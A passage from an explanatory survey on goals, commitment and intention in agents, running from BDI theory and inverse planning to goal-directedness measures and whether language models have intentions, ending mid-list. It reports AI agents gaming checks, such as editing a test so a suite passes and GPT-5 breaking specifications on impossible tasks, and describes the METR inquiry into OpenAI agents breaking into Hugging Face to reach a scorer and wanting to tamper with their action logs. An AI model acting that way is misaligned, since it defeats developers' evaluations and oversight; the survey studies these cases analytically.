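Rao and Georgeff's 1991 article offers three rules for dropping an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention once it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only as long as it still has the corresponding goal. An agent can mix these rules, for instance by being willing to change its ends but not its chosen means.

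The slides use a household robot called Willie to illustrate what goes wrong. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but later explains that it decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes it more committed. The owner asks for a beer again, then says never mind, but Willie brings it anyway. After further work by the manufacturer, Willie fetches the last beer, smashes the bottle and leaves. It had kept its commitment until fulfilling it became impossible, as its specification required. Rules for dropping intentions therefore aren't enough. Willie's intention to deliver the beer should also rule out smashing the bottle. Bratman gives plans this filtering role.

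The slides report experiments by Kinny and Georgeff, who compared bold agents, which never paused to reconsider their intentions, with cautious ones, which did so after every action. Bold agents did well when the environment changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast, because they noticed intentions that could no longer succeed and unexpected opportunities. Ideally an agent would deliberate again only when doing so would change its intentions, but it can't know this in advance, so it needs a quick way of guessing. Because the best balance depends on the environment, an observer can't call an agent too stubborn without knowing how fast its surroundings change.

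*Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) describes a dialogue system that applies the 1990 principles of persistent goals and intentions. In one example, Eva is helping a user to get a vaccination and asks how old the user is. The user asks why. Eva uses the plan that led to the question to explain that it has to check whether the user is eligible, then apologises and asks for the user's age again. Its goal survives the interruption because the system stores goals separately from the dialogue.

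### Procedures to run and states to reach

A program can store a goal as a procedure to run or as a state to reach. Khan reports that most agent programming languages of the time stored procedures, which programmers wrote in advance and which made the systems fast. But a program that stores only a procedure has no record of the procedure's purpose.

Whether an agent stores a procedure or a goal matters when the procedure fails to achieve the goal or becomes unnecessary. Suppose the coding agent stores only the procedure "change 2 to 3 in the test file and rerun the suite". If the file is read-only, the procedure fails and the agent has no goal to guide another attempt. If the edit goes through but the suite fails for some other reason, the agent has completed every step and stops. An agent that stores the goal state "the suite passes" can compare it with the result in both cases and look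 for another way to reach it. It can also stop early if a colleague fixes the bug first.

Programmers can get part of this benefit by adding checks to a procedure. The agent tests whether the desired state already holds before running the procedure, and tests again afterward. If the state still doesn't hold, the agent treats the attempt as a failure and can try its other procedures for reaching that state. It can't invent a new one, whereas a planner that works from a description of the state may be able to.

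Storing a description of the intended state makes an agent more persistent, but the agent may reach that state by unwanted means if the description allows them. "The suite passes" is also true after an edit to the test, so an agent that stored only those words could edit the test as soon as its repair failed and count that as a success. The procedure was safer in this respect. A developer who wants an agent to be flexible about means has to rule out the forbidden ones in the description, for example by asking for a suite that passes with the original tests.

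### Fast cycles and distant goals in LIDA

Stan Franklin developed LIDA, a general architecture for human, animal and artificial minds. *Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives in Autonomous Agents*, by Kronsted, Neemeh and colleagues, describes LIDA's cycle, which takes roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds in humans, a much shorter timescale than that of Bratman's plans. In each cycle, the agent updates a model of its present situation. Small specialised processes pick out the parts of the model relevant to them, and these parts compete for attention. LIDA broadcasts the winner to almost all its modules, which can learn from it, and then usually selects an action.

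LIDA's memory stores each action the agent can take, along with the situations it suits and the result that usually follows. When LIDA selects an action, it also starts a process that watches for that result. A single cycle is therefore enough to choose an action with a result in view, but not to carry out a long-term intention such as training for a triathlon.

Kronsted and colleagues therefore add distal intentions, which they define as goals that the agent cannot fulfil immediately. They say that without distal intentions, someone who loves cheesesteaks would choose one every time they were hungry, even if they planned to get fit. Longer-term intentions and the agent's story about itself influence particular choices by adding support for some options and objections to others. Someone who finds buying concert tickets and saving for a car equally beneficial may decide by asking what kind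 of person they are.

This specifies how longer-term intentions enter action selection, which the logics don't do. The definition is loose, since a goal that an agent can't fulfil today may also be one that it will abandon tomorrow. Kronsted and colleagues add that genuine distal intentions contain a commitment and are therefore hard to change. This commitment serves the function of a plan, and an intention can lack it even when its goal is far in the future.

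### What a language-model agent carries forward

Developers normally leave a language model's parameters fixed while an agent works on a task. Most of what carries over from one step to the next is text: the user's request, the commands and outputs so far, and any plan or to-do list the agent has written. We can ask which parts of Bratman's account this text satisfies without settling whether a language model can commit to anything, which some philosophers deny.

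A to-do list looks most like a partial plan. The item "get the suite passing" states a result, leaves the means open, and can wait while the agent does something else. "Change line 40" is a procedure, and if the line has moved, the agent must find the reason for the change elsewhere in the text. The record of past commands is a weaker substitute for a plan because it shows what the agent did but often not why. In long sessions, the surrounding software may replace older text with a summary. If the summary mentions the edit to the test but omits that it was temporary, the agent may never undo it.

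A written list may also have no influence on what the agent does. An investigator can delete or change an item and see whether the agent's later actions change too. If they don't, the agent may be working out what to do from the request at every step. This can look just like commitment, because the same request in similar circumstances will usually produce the same answer. To tell the two apart, the investigator could give the agent two equally good repairs, wait until it has begun one, and then make the other slightly quicker to finish. An agent that keeps to its plans should carry on unless the difference is large, while one that recalculates at every step should switch.

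Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its given goal "goal drift". Gervais and Nay's web-server agents showed no sign of it. Their persistence fits single-minded commitment, but nobody gave them a competing goal. The simulated investors in the 2026 study by Menon and colleagues did have a competing goal. Some models switched to it at once, as if their original goal depended on the request. Others kept pursuing the original goal, as Willie did when he brought a beer that was no longer wanted.

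In the same study, most of the models that inherited a portfolio named the new goal correctly but kept the shares that served the old one. If they believed that selling those shares would have served the new goal, they did not meet Bratman's demand that agents fit means to ends. Asking them for their goal would not have revealed the fault, which appeared only in what they did with the existing shares. The old goal had been in force for at most 32 steps in this experiment, whereas a coding session can run to hundreds.

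An agent can be reluctant to switch without having drifted from its goal. In Kinny and Georgeff's terms, GPT-5 was bolder than the human players in the sea-animal experiment, and boldness would have served it well if the values had changed less. Repeating an action does not necessarily show commitment to its result. The small agents that repeated failed tool calls stuck to a means that wasn't working, whereas an agent committed to the result would have tried something else.

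The impossible programming tasks of Zhong and colleagues test whether an agent will give up when it should. No correct program could pass. Under both Cohen and Levesque's rule and Rao and Georgeff's single-minded rule, an agent whose goal was to pass with correct code should have dropped that goal once it discovered this. GPT-5 often broke the specification instead, but it did so far less often when it could flag a task for a human. An agent may therefore keep pursuing an impossible goal partly because it has no acceptable way to stop.

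None of these studies isolates what keeps an agent to its goal. An experimenter could stop a long session halfway and restart it with one part of the text missing, such as the to-do list or the record of past commands. If the agent kept to its goal without the list but abandoned it without the record, its earlier actions would have been keeping it to the goal, and the list would only have described them.

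## Working out an agent's goal from the actions it selects

In most of the examples so far, we specified what the coding agent valued and worked out what it would do. Someone watching a real agent has to reason in the other direction. They see it open the test file, change a number and rerun the suite, and have to infer what result it was trying to produce. Different combinations of goals and beliefs can lead to the same edit, so the observer has to make assumptions about what the agent believes and how well it chooses its actions.

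### Dennett, Davidson and Stalnaker on interpretation

Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if ascribing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. On this view, having a goal consists in fitting such an explanation, so the explanation is more than evidence of a goal hidden inside the system.

Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), describes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, assume that it will work as designed, or treat it as a rational agent. Dennett calls the third way the intentional stance. We work out what the agent ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess player who cannot follow a program's code can still expect it to capture an undefended queen. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*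 (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Attributing this belief to the bear helps us anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes.

Dennett holds that anything we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss a pattern, because the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and only the intentional description groups these together.

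Donald Davidson imagines an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on what it means and on what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. He later extended it to desires, since what someone chooses depends on both what they believe and what they value. An interpreter can therefore ascribe a goal only as part of a larger pattern of attitudes. Davidson also held that only creatures with language have beliefs, so he would ascribe beliefs to far fewer things than Dennett would.

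Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), defines belief and desire in terms of each other, roughly as follows:

- An agent desires that *P* if it is disposed to do what would tend to make *P* true, supposing that its beliefs are correct.
- An agent believes that *P* if it is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy its desires, supposing that *P* and its other beliefs are correct.

By these definitions, the coding agent may want the suite to pass and believe the edit will make it pass, or it may equally want the suite to fail and believe the edit will make it fail. Stalnaker deals with such pairs by adding that beliefs get their content partly from what normally causes them. The agent has just read the test and the error message, which would normally lead it to believe the edit will make the suite pass, and nothing it has read would normally lead it to believe the opposite.

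### Thermostats and lookup tables

Critics often object that interpretationism attributes goals to too many things. We can predict a thermostat's behavior by saying that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is at 18°C. Dennett accepts this as a limiting case, but points out that we gain almost nothing over describing how the thermostat works. Its states also have very little content. The same switch could control the water level in a tank, so nothing about it singles out rooms or warmth. Fewer interpretations fit as we add sensors and ways of acting, which makes having a goal a matter of degree, as it is with the guarantee test.

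Ned Block raised an objection in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. We could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but it only looks them up. Block concludes that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour.

One reply is that such a table would need more entries than there are particles in the universe, so the example has little bearing on real systems. A table small enough to exist can be detected by trying inputs it doesn't contain, just as a new test would expose the coding agents' memorised answers. But Block's point is about what would be true if the machine *did* exist, so this reply doesn't answer it. Interpretationists have to either accept that his machine has beliefs or add a condition about what goes on inside it. The objection matters less to an investigator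 who treats behaviour only as evidence of a goal, since behaviour can be good evidence even if an impossible machine could imitate it.

### Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

Psychologists and computer scientists have turned interpretation into a calculation. A planner takes a goal and works out what to do, so an observer can run this process backwards. If *g* is a possible goal, *a* the observed actions and *s* the situation, Bayes' rule gives

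$$P(g \mid a, s) \propto P(a \mid g, s)\,P(g \mid s)$$

The first term on the right is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way, and the second is how likely the goal was beforehand. Suppose an agent that wants only to pass the tests would begin by opening the test file 80% of the time, and one that wants correct code would do so 20% of the time. If we start out thinking both goals are equally likely, seeing the agent open the file first raises the probability that it wants only to pass the tests from 50% to 80%. If we start out thinking nine agents in ten want correct code, that probability rises only from 10% to about 31%.

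Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether people reason like this. They showed people an animated figure moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked places, stopped the animation partway, and asked how likely each place was to be the figure's goal. The average ratings had a correlation above 0.9 with the predictions of a model in which the figure moves fairly efficiently and may change its goal. A simple rule based on the latest movement did almost as well, so the researchers also asked people what the figure's goal had been at an earlier point in its path. The model predicted these answers better than the rule did. This is good evidence about how people infer goals, but it doesn't show that their inferences are right, because both the model and the people's inferences depend on the assumption that the figure moves efficiently.

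Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to machine learning. It starts with a policy and looks for the reward, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. An engineer may prefer this to copying the behaviour because a machine that has learned the reward can use it to choose actions in a new environment, and may outperform the person it learned from.

Methods for inferring an agent's goal from its actions have developed largely by allowing for mistakes, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Early methods looked for the reward that made the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. Later ones assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose good options but make random errors. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. If someone who wants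 to eat well buys a doughnut every time they pass a certain shop, the method will infer that they prefer doughnuts.

### The same behaviour with opposite goals

The noisy model has a parameter *β* for the agent's degree of rationality. With two options, it gives

$$\frac{P(\text{edit})}{P(\text{repair})} = e^{\beta\,[R(\text{edit}) - R(\text{repair})]}$$

where *R* is how much the agent values each option. At *β* = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as *β* grows it chooses the better option more reliably. A negative *β* means that it favours the *worse* option. Suppose we watch the coding agent for a long time and see it edit 80% of the time and repair 20% of the time. Editing is four times as common, so the exponent must be log 4, or about 1.39. We can't tell which values of *β* and *R* produced it.

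| How much more the agent values editing | Degree of rationality *β* | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.46 | 80% |
| 0.3 points | 4.62 | 80% |
| −3 points | −0.46 | 80% |

The agent in the bottom row prefers repairing and usually does the opposite. We might hope to expose it by watching what it does in other situations, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this won't work. Call the process that turns a reward function into a policy a planner, *p*, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any planner we can define an opposite, −*p*, which reverses the sign of the reward and then does what *p* would do. If we give this planner the opposite reward,

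$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

An agent that picks the action with the highest value and an agent that picks the one with the lowest have opposite goals. If the second agent's values are the negatives of the first's, they have the same policy and act alike in every situation it covers. In an earlier example, editing the test was worth 9, repairing the code 6 and doing nothing 0, so the first agent edits the test. The second agent chooses the lowest of −9, −6 and 0, so it also edits the test. If we make the test file read-only, both agents repair the code, since 6 is the highest remaining value for the first and −6 is the lowest for the second.

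Less informative explanations are also possible. The agent might value nothing and follow a fixed rule, or value only doing exactly what it does in each situation. Since a planner can ignore the reward completely, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the signs of both adds very little to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish the anti-rational agent from the rational one. The empty explanations are among the shortest, because every explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and these contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation of a person would also have to describe their biases, such as why an irrelevant number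 affects what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, though they do not prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character, but we would first have to decide which explanation was right.

If we only want to predict an agent whose policy we already know, we can ignore these results, because all the explanations predict the same actions. They matter if we want to help the agent or expect its planning to change. If the developer fixed whatever was wrong with the coding agent's planning, an agent that wanted passing suites would get them more often, whereas an anti-rational agent that wanted failing suites would become rational and start breaking them. Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with machines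 that infer what people want and then pursue it. If such a machine cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the worst possible loss.

### Which assumptions and interventions help

People often agree about each other's goals, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include views about what counts as acting reasonably.

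The most useful assumption is that the agent is at least somewhat competent, which excludes negative values of *β*. For trained software, the training process independently supports this assumption because it makes rewarded actions more likely. But it only supports the assumption that the program is good at something that correlated with reward, which may not be what its developers intended, as in CoinRun.

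Restricting the possible goals also makes an agent's goal easier to infer. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's observers had only three places to consider, which ruled out a goal such as "wherever the figure happens to go" that would fit any path. With a coding agent, we might consider only results that a developer or the training process could plausibly have encouraged.

Interventions can then distinguish between the remaining goals. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can design new environments and watch the agent act in them can in principle identify its goal. But Arghal, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that this requires an agent that sees everything relevant, acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet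 these conditions. Interventions of this kind also cannot exclude the anti-rational agent, because its policy matches the rational agent's in every environment. Excluding it requires evidence about how the agent chooses, such as program code that picks the option with the highest value.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) addresses whether a system has a goal at all by comparing two explanations of its behaviour. The system may be a device, which follows a rule linking inputs to outputs, or an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best action towards it, with an occasional random one. The method assigns higher prior probability to goals that a short program can describe, then calculates the probability that the system is an agent. A mouse that always walks towards the smell of cheese is easy to describe as a device. If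 it also takes detours round walls and opens doors, describing it as a device requires many more rules, and "it is trying to get the cheese" becomes the better explanation.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and tests for this by intervening on those effects. Suppose a mouse is in a maze with some cheese, and we rewire the maze so that stepping left moves the mouse right. If the mouse changes how it chooses steps as a result, its steps are decisions; otherwise they aren't, at least with respect to the cheese. The experimenter has to label which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them, and the test gives only a yes-or-no answer.

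MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this answer with a number, which they base on Dennett's idea. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by supposing that it is optimising that function. They define the goal-directedness of a policy *π* with respect to utility *U* as

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

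Here *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is what the agent knows when making it, and |*D*| is the number of options. The set *Π*<sub>*U*</sub> contains the most random kind of prediction allowed by each level of success the agent could have. The formula takes the accuracy of the best of these predictions and subtracts the accuracy of guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also assigns a probability of 0.8 to this move, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

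A mouse that always *avoided* the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the measure treats the worst possible performance the same as the best, since both are unlikely to be accidents. One could make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance. But this assumes that the agent is competent, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed we can't derive from its behaviour.

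MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. As they made the agent's choices more random, its score fell towards 0. When they enlarged the goal area, the score of an agent that always chose optimally also fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to succeed. The agent still scored highly for some narrower goal, because it always headed for the nearest part of the area.

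The measure doesn't reliably distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a final goal only through some intermediate result, the agent must look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final goal. Suppose the coding agent's edit can affect the developer's approval only by making the suite pass. The agent must then look at least as goal-directed towards a pass as towards approval. To separate the two, an investigator has to give the agent another way to win approval, or a way to make the suite pass without winning approval.

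Scores also depend on what we measure. Any agent that never acts randomly gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. But if we leave out the result the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there is none.

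### Unwilling or unable

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability} - \text{random performance}}$$

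A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Suppose towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and a model builds towers that average 16 cm. If it could have averaged 17 cm, it scores 0.5. A weaker model that could average only 16 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. The models had to build towers from three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. They could measure the blocks as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder would measure each block several times and average the results.

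To find out what each model *could* do, the researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height. They recorded its errors, then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Three further tasks involved arranging the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In two of these, the model also had to build the towers while some of its actions went wrong and random extracts from Wikipedia appeared. The researchers ran each model 30 times on every task.

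Most models did not make full use of their abilities. They all took significantly fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. No model built the equal towers perfectly when things went wrong, but these two scored very highly because they built about as well as in a simple building test. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on that test but no better than the others on the larger task, so it scored lower.

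The models ranked similarly across tasks, and the ranking mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did less well than it was capable of. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

Given these results, lack of ability is a poor explanation for the missing measurements. Everitt and colleagues also checked that longer inputs did not explain them. But the score measures only how fully a model pursued the goal in its instructions. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and a model with that second goal could have been making a reasonable trade-off when it stopped measuring. The behaviour therefore fits both a model that only partly pursues one goal and a model that fully pursues two. An experimenter could distinguish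 these by varying how many commands measuring takes, for example by letting the model take ten measurements with one command.

### Where behaviour stops being informative

Even if we knew exactly what an agent wanted and that it always chose the action it believed was best, we might not be able to predict what it would do in new circumstances. Bellot and colleagues show this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants the best average outcome. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works for past patients, who come in five equally common types, two of which have healthy blood pressure. Doctors then use the system for patients who all take a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure.

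| Types of patient who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients with healthy blood pressure | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Other past patients | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Everyone on the second drug, if the AI has world model 1 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Everyone on the second drug, if the AI has world model 2 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Both world models fit all the past cases, so we can't tell from the AI's behaviour so far which one it has. It will choose B if it has the first and A if it has the second. The past cases don't show how the three other types would respond if their blood pressure improved, so the AI could believe almost anything about that.

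Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can still rule out a choice. We can rule out A only if B would do better even on the assumptions least favourable to B and most favourable to A. Here B might help only the two types we know about, and A might help one of those and all three of the others, so we can't rule out A. If 90% of past patients had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B would help at least 90% of people on the second drug and A at most 55%, so we could safely predict B. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to what an agent will do in circumstances that were already common when we observed it. The researchers also prove that we can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

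Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MacDermott and colleagues' measures only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes.

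These two cases weaken the measure only slightly. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for anything it can't affect, and 0 is a reasonable score when the behaviour provides no evidence either way. In that case we should also expect every way of behaving to get the same score, the result Rajcic and Søgaard object to.

Their argument about how finely to describe goals is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might not come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. The coding agent might want the suite to pass, or to pass before the developer gets back. Each added detail produces another goal, and we could keep adding details indefinitely. We can test some of them, for example by telling the agent that the developer will be away all week, but we have to decide which differences are worth testing, so the ascription depends partly on our interests.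 It still isn't arbitrary, because the agent's response to each test doesn't depend on those interests.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the cheese. If the first mouse sees the second walk away from it, the second may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To work out which, the first mouse has to model the second, which may be modelling the first. The calculations quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. Most measures avoid the problem by assuming a single agent, which is a serious limitation now that developers run agents in large groups.

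### Ascribing motives to real systems

Researchers have reported that some language models appear to scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Several teams reported that apes were forming sentences, but Herbert Terrace concluded from recordings of the chimpanzee Nim that Nim was largely responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, including overreliance on striking anecdotes, a readiness to describe models in human terms and the lack of a clear theory of scheming.

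The criticism concerns the evidence and does not show that models have no hidden goals. Better experiments can address it, such as Shkolnikov's comparison of managers who knew about the trader's secret tip with managers who did not.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced a harder case in summer 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out whether the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks or for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

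They had the agents' chains of thought, the text the models wrote while working out what to do. They used other AI agents to analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour, and to label every motive each one expressed. These labelled 97 agents as seeking information about or access to the scorer, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. In the analysis, the main motive was understanding or gaining access to the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

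The agents' situation supports the same conclusion. They had already found a way to generate the secret codes that counted as answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. This is close to an unplanned guarantee test. The agents kept going when they already had the answers, so the answers can't have been the only thing they wanted. The test doesn't rule out an interest in solutions, because a record of someone else's attempt could still have helped make an answer look legitimate.

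The labels are weaker evidence of the agents' motives than the percentages make them seem. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and found that the analysing agents made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agents they were reading about. The two motives also overlapped, since an agent could want a record of another attempt to learn about the scorer. Almost all the agents expressed both motives, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful. Asking for one main motive may therefore have imposed a distinction that the agents did not make.

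The written reasoning may not reflect what drove the agents' choices. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents wanted to tamper with the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. This is some reason to trust the reasoning, though a model can give a misleading account of its choices without trying to deceive anyone. An experimenter could check by giving the agents full details of the scorer and seeing whether they still wanted the private data. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that Wijk and colleagues could not query and that OpenAI has since deactivated.

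## Whether language-model agents have goals and intentions of their own

When Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had to rely on what the agents did and wrote. Researchers who can run a model themselves can also record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token, and change them to see how its output changes. Some philosophers use such experiments to ask whether a language model has beliefs, desires or intentions, a project that David Chalmers calls propositional interpretability.

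Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the usual procedure for testing whether a model has intentions. A philosopher lists what intentions typically do, picks an internal state of the model, and checks whether that state does those things. The procedure suits representationalists, who think an intention requires an internal state with the right content and causal role. Interpretationists can use the results too, because internal states may help predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet.

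### Williams's five properties

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, followed this procedure in a paper called *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?* and explained it in an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* He took five properties of intentions from the philosophical literature, relying heavily on Bratman:

- **Directive function.** An intention has the job of making the world match its content, like the list that Anscombe's shopper carries.
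- **Distality.** An intention can concern the next second, like clicking one's fingers, or a time decades away, like retiring.
- **Abstraction.** A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job leaves nearly everything open.
- **Commitment.** An intention settles on one of several incompatible options and resists reconsideration.
- **Planning.** An intention leads to further intentions about means and rules out others that conflict with it.

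Williams doubts that there is a clear yes or no answer to whether models have intentions, because a state could have only some of these properties, which he doesn't offer as a definition, or have them only to some degree.

He checked two kinds of internal state against the list. Eric Todd and colleagues had discovered the first kind, called function vectors, by giving models pairs of opposites such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", followed by a single word. The models usually produced its opposite. Todd's team identified the parts of the model that contributed most to this, averaged their outputs over many examples and added the averages together. The resulting list of numbers, or vector, can make a model perform the task without any examples. If researchers add it while a model is processing the word "common", the model produces "rare". Other vectors make a model translate English into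 Spanish or name a country's capital.

The second kind of state is an output feature, a pattern of activity that makes a particular output more likely. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for output features by replacing parts of a model with components that imitate those parts but are easier to interpret.

### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's researchers asked their model Claude to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written the line word by word and chosen a rhyme only at the end, or picked the last word first and written the rest of the line to lead to it.

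The evidence favours the second explanation. A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. When researchers suppressed this feature, the second line became unlikely to end in "rabbit". The feature also influenced the earlier words in that line.

This is a small example of the difference between a selected action and an expected result. At the start of the second line, the action is to write "His", and the result is a line that ends in "rabbit". A state that represents the result helps select the action, and a program that merely repeats rewarded moves would lack such a state. The process also included a step from end to means, in which a more general feature for rhyming with "it" activated the features for "rabbit" and other suitable endings.

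Williams thinks these states do fairly well on distality and abstraction. A function vector specifies a task rather than a word, and according to Friedman and Duede's summary of his paper, both kinds of state can concern outputs at least ten tokens ahead. This is much less distant than what a person considers when planning for retirement, but it suggests that models could represent more distant results.

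He has two reservations about directive function. The first concerns what "function" means. If it means only an effect on the rest of the system, both kinds of state have a directive function. But on some accounts, including Butlin's, a state's function depends on its history. A model trained only to predict the next word of existing texts generates no text during training. Its states may have survived because they improved its predictions, and their ability to steer its writing may be a useful side effect. This reservation is weaker for coding agents, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning on what they write and do. The second is that a model produces nothing while it reads a prompt, so a state that later directs its output may at that stage only describe the text.

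In an abstract on his PhilPeople page, Iwan Williams writes that some states of language models resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. He sounds more positive about planning in the interview than in Friedman and Duede's summary, according to which the states constrain one another without fully excluding alternatives. In a later paper with Nina Rajcic, Anders Søgaard and others, he goes further, arguing that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of artists may arise in some generative models.

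### Does the model settle on anything?

Williams finds the resemblance to intention weakest on commitment. While the feature for "rabbit" was active, so were features for "habit" and "grab it", and all of them affected the words that followed. The software running the model also usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so another run might end the line in "habit". An intention to end on "rabbit" would have ruled out the other endings, but the model seems only to lean towards one.

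Friedman and Duede reply that people keep alternatives in mind too. We often choose how to carry out plan A so that plan B stays open. For example, someone who plans to catch a bus may choose the stop nearest the taxis. Does the model do something similar when it writes a line that could end either way?

The reply shows that an agent can be committed to one option while keeping another active. But the walker takes a taxi because the bus hasn't come, whereas the software can draw "habit" even when nothing is wrong with "rabbit". To support the comparison, researchers would have to show that the software draws "habit" mainly when "rabbit" becomes unsuitable, for example because someone has inserted a word that doesn't fit "rabbit".

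Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that these random draws never amount to choices. The argument concerns moral responsibility, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent capable of commitment can be morally responsible.
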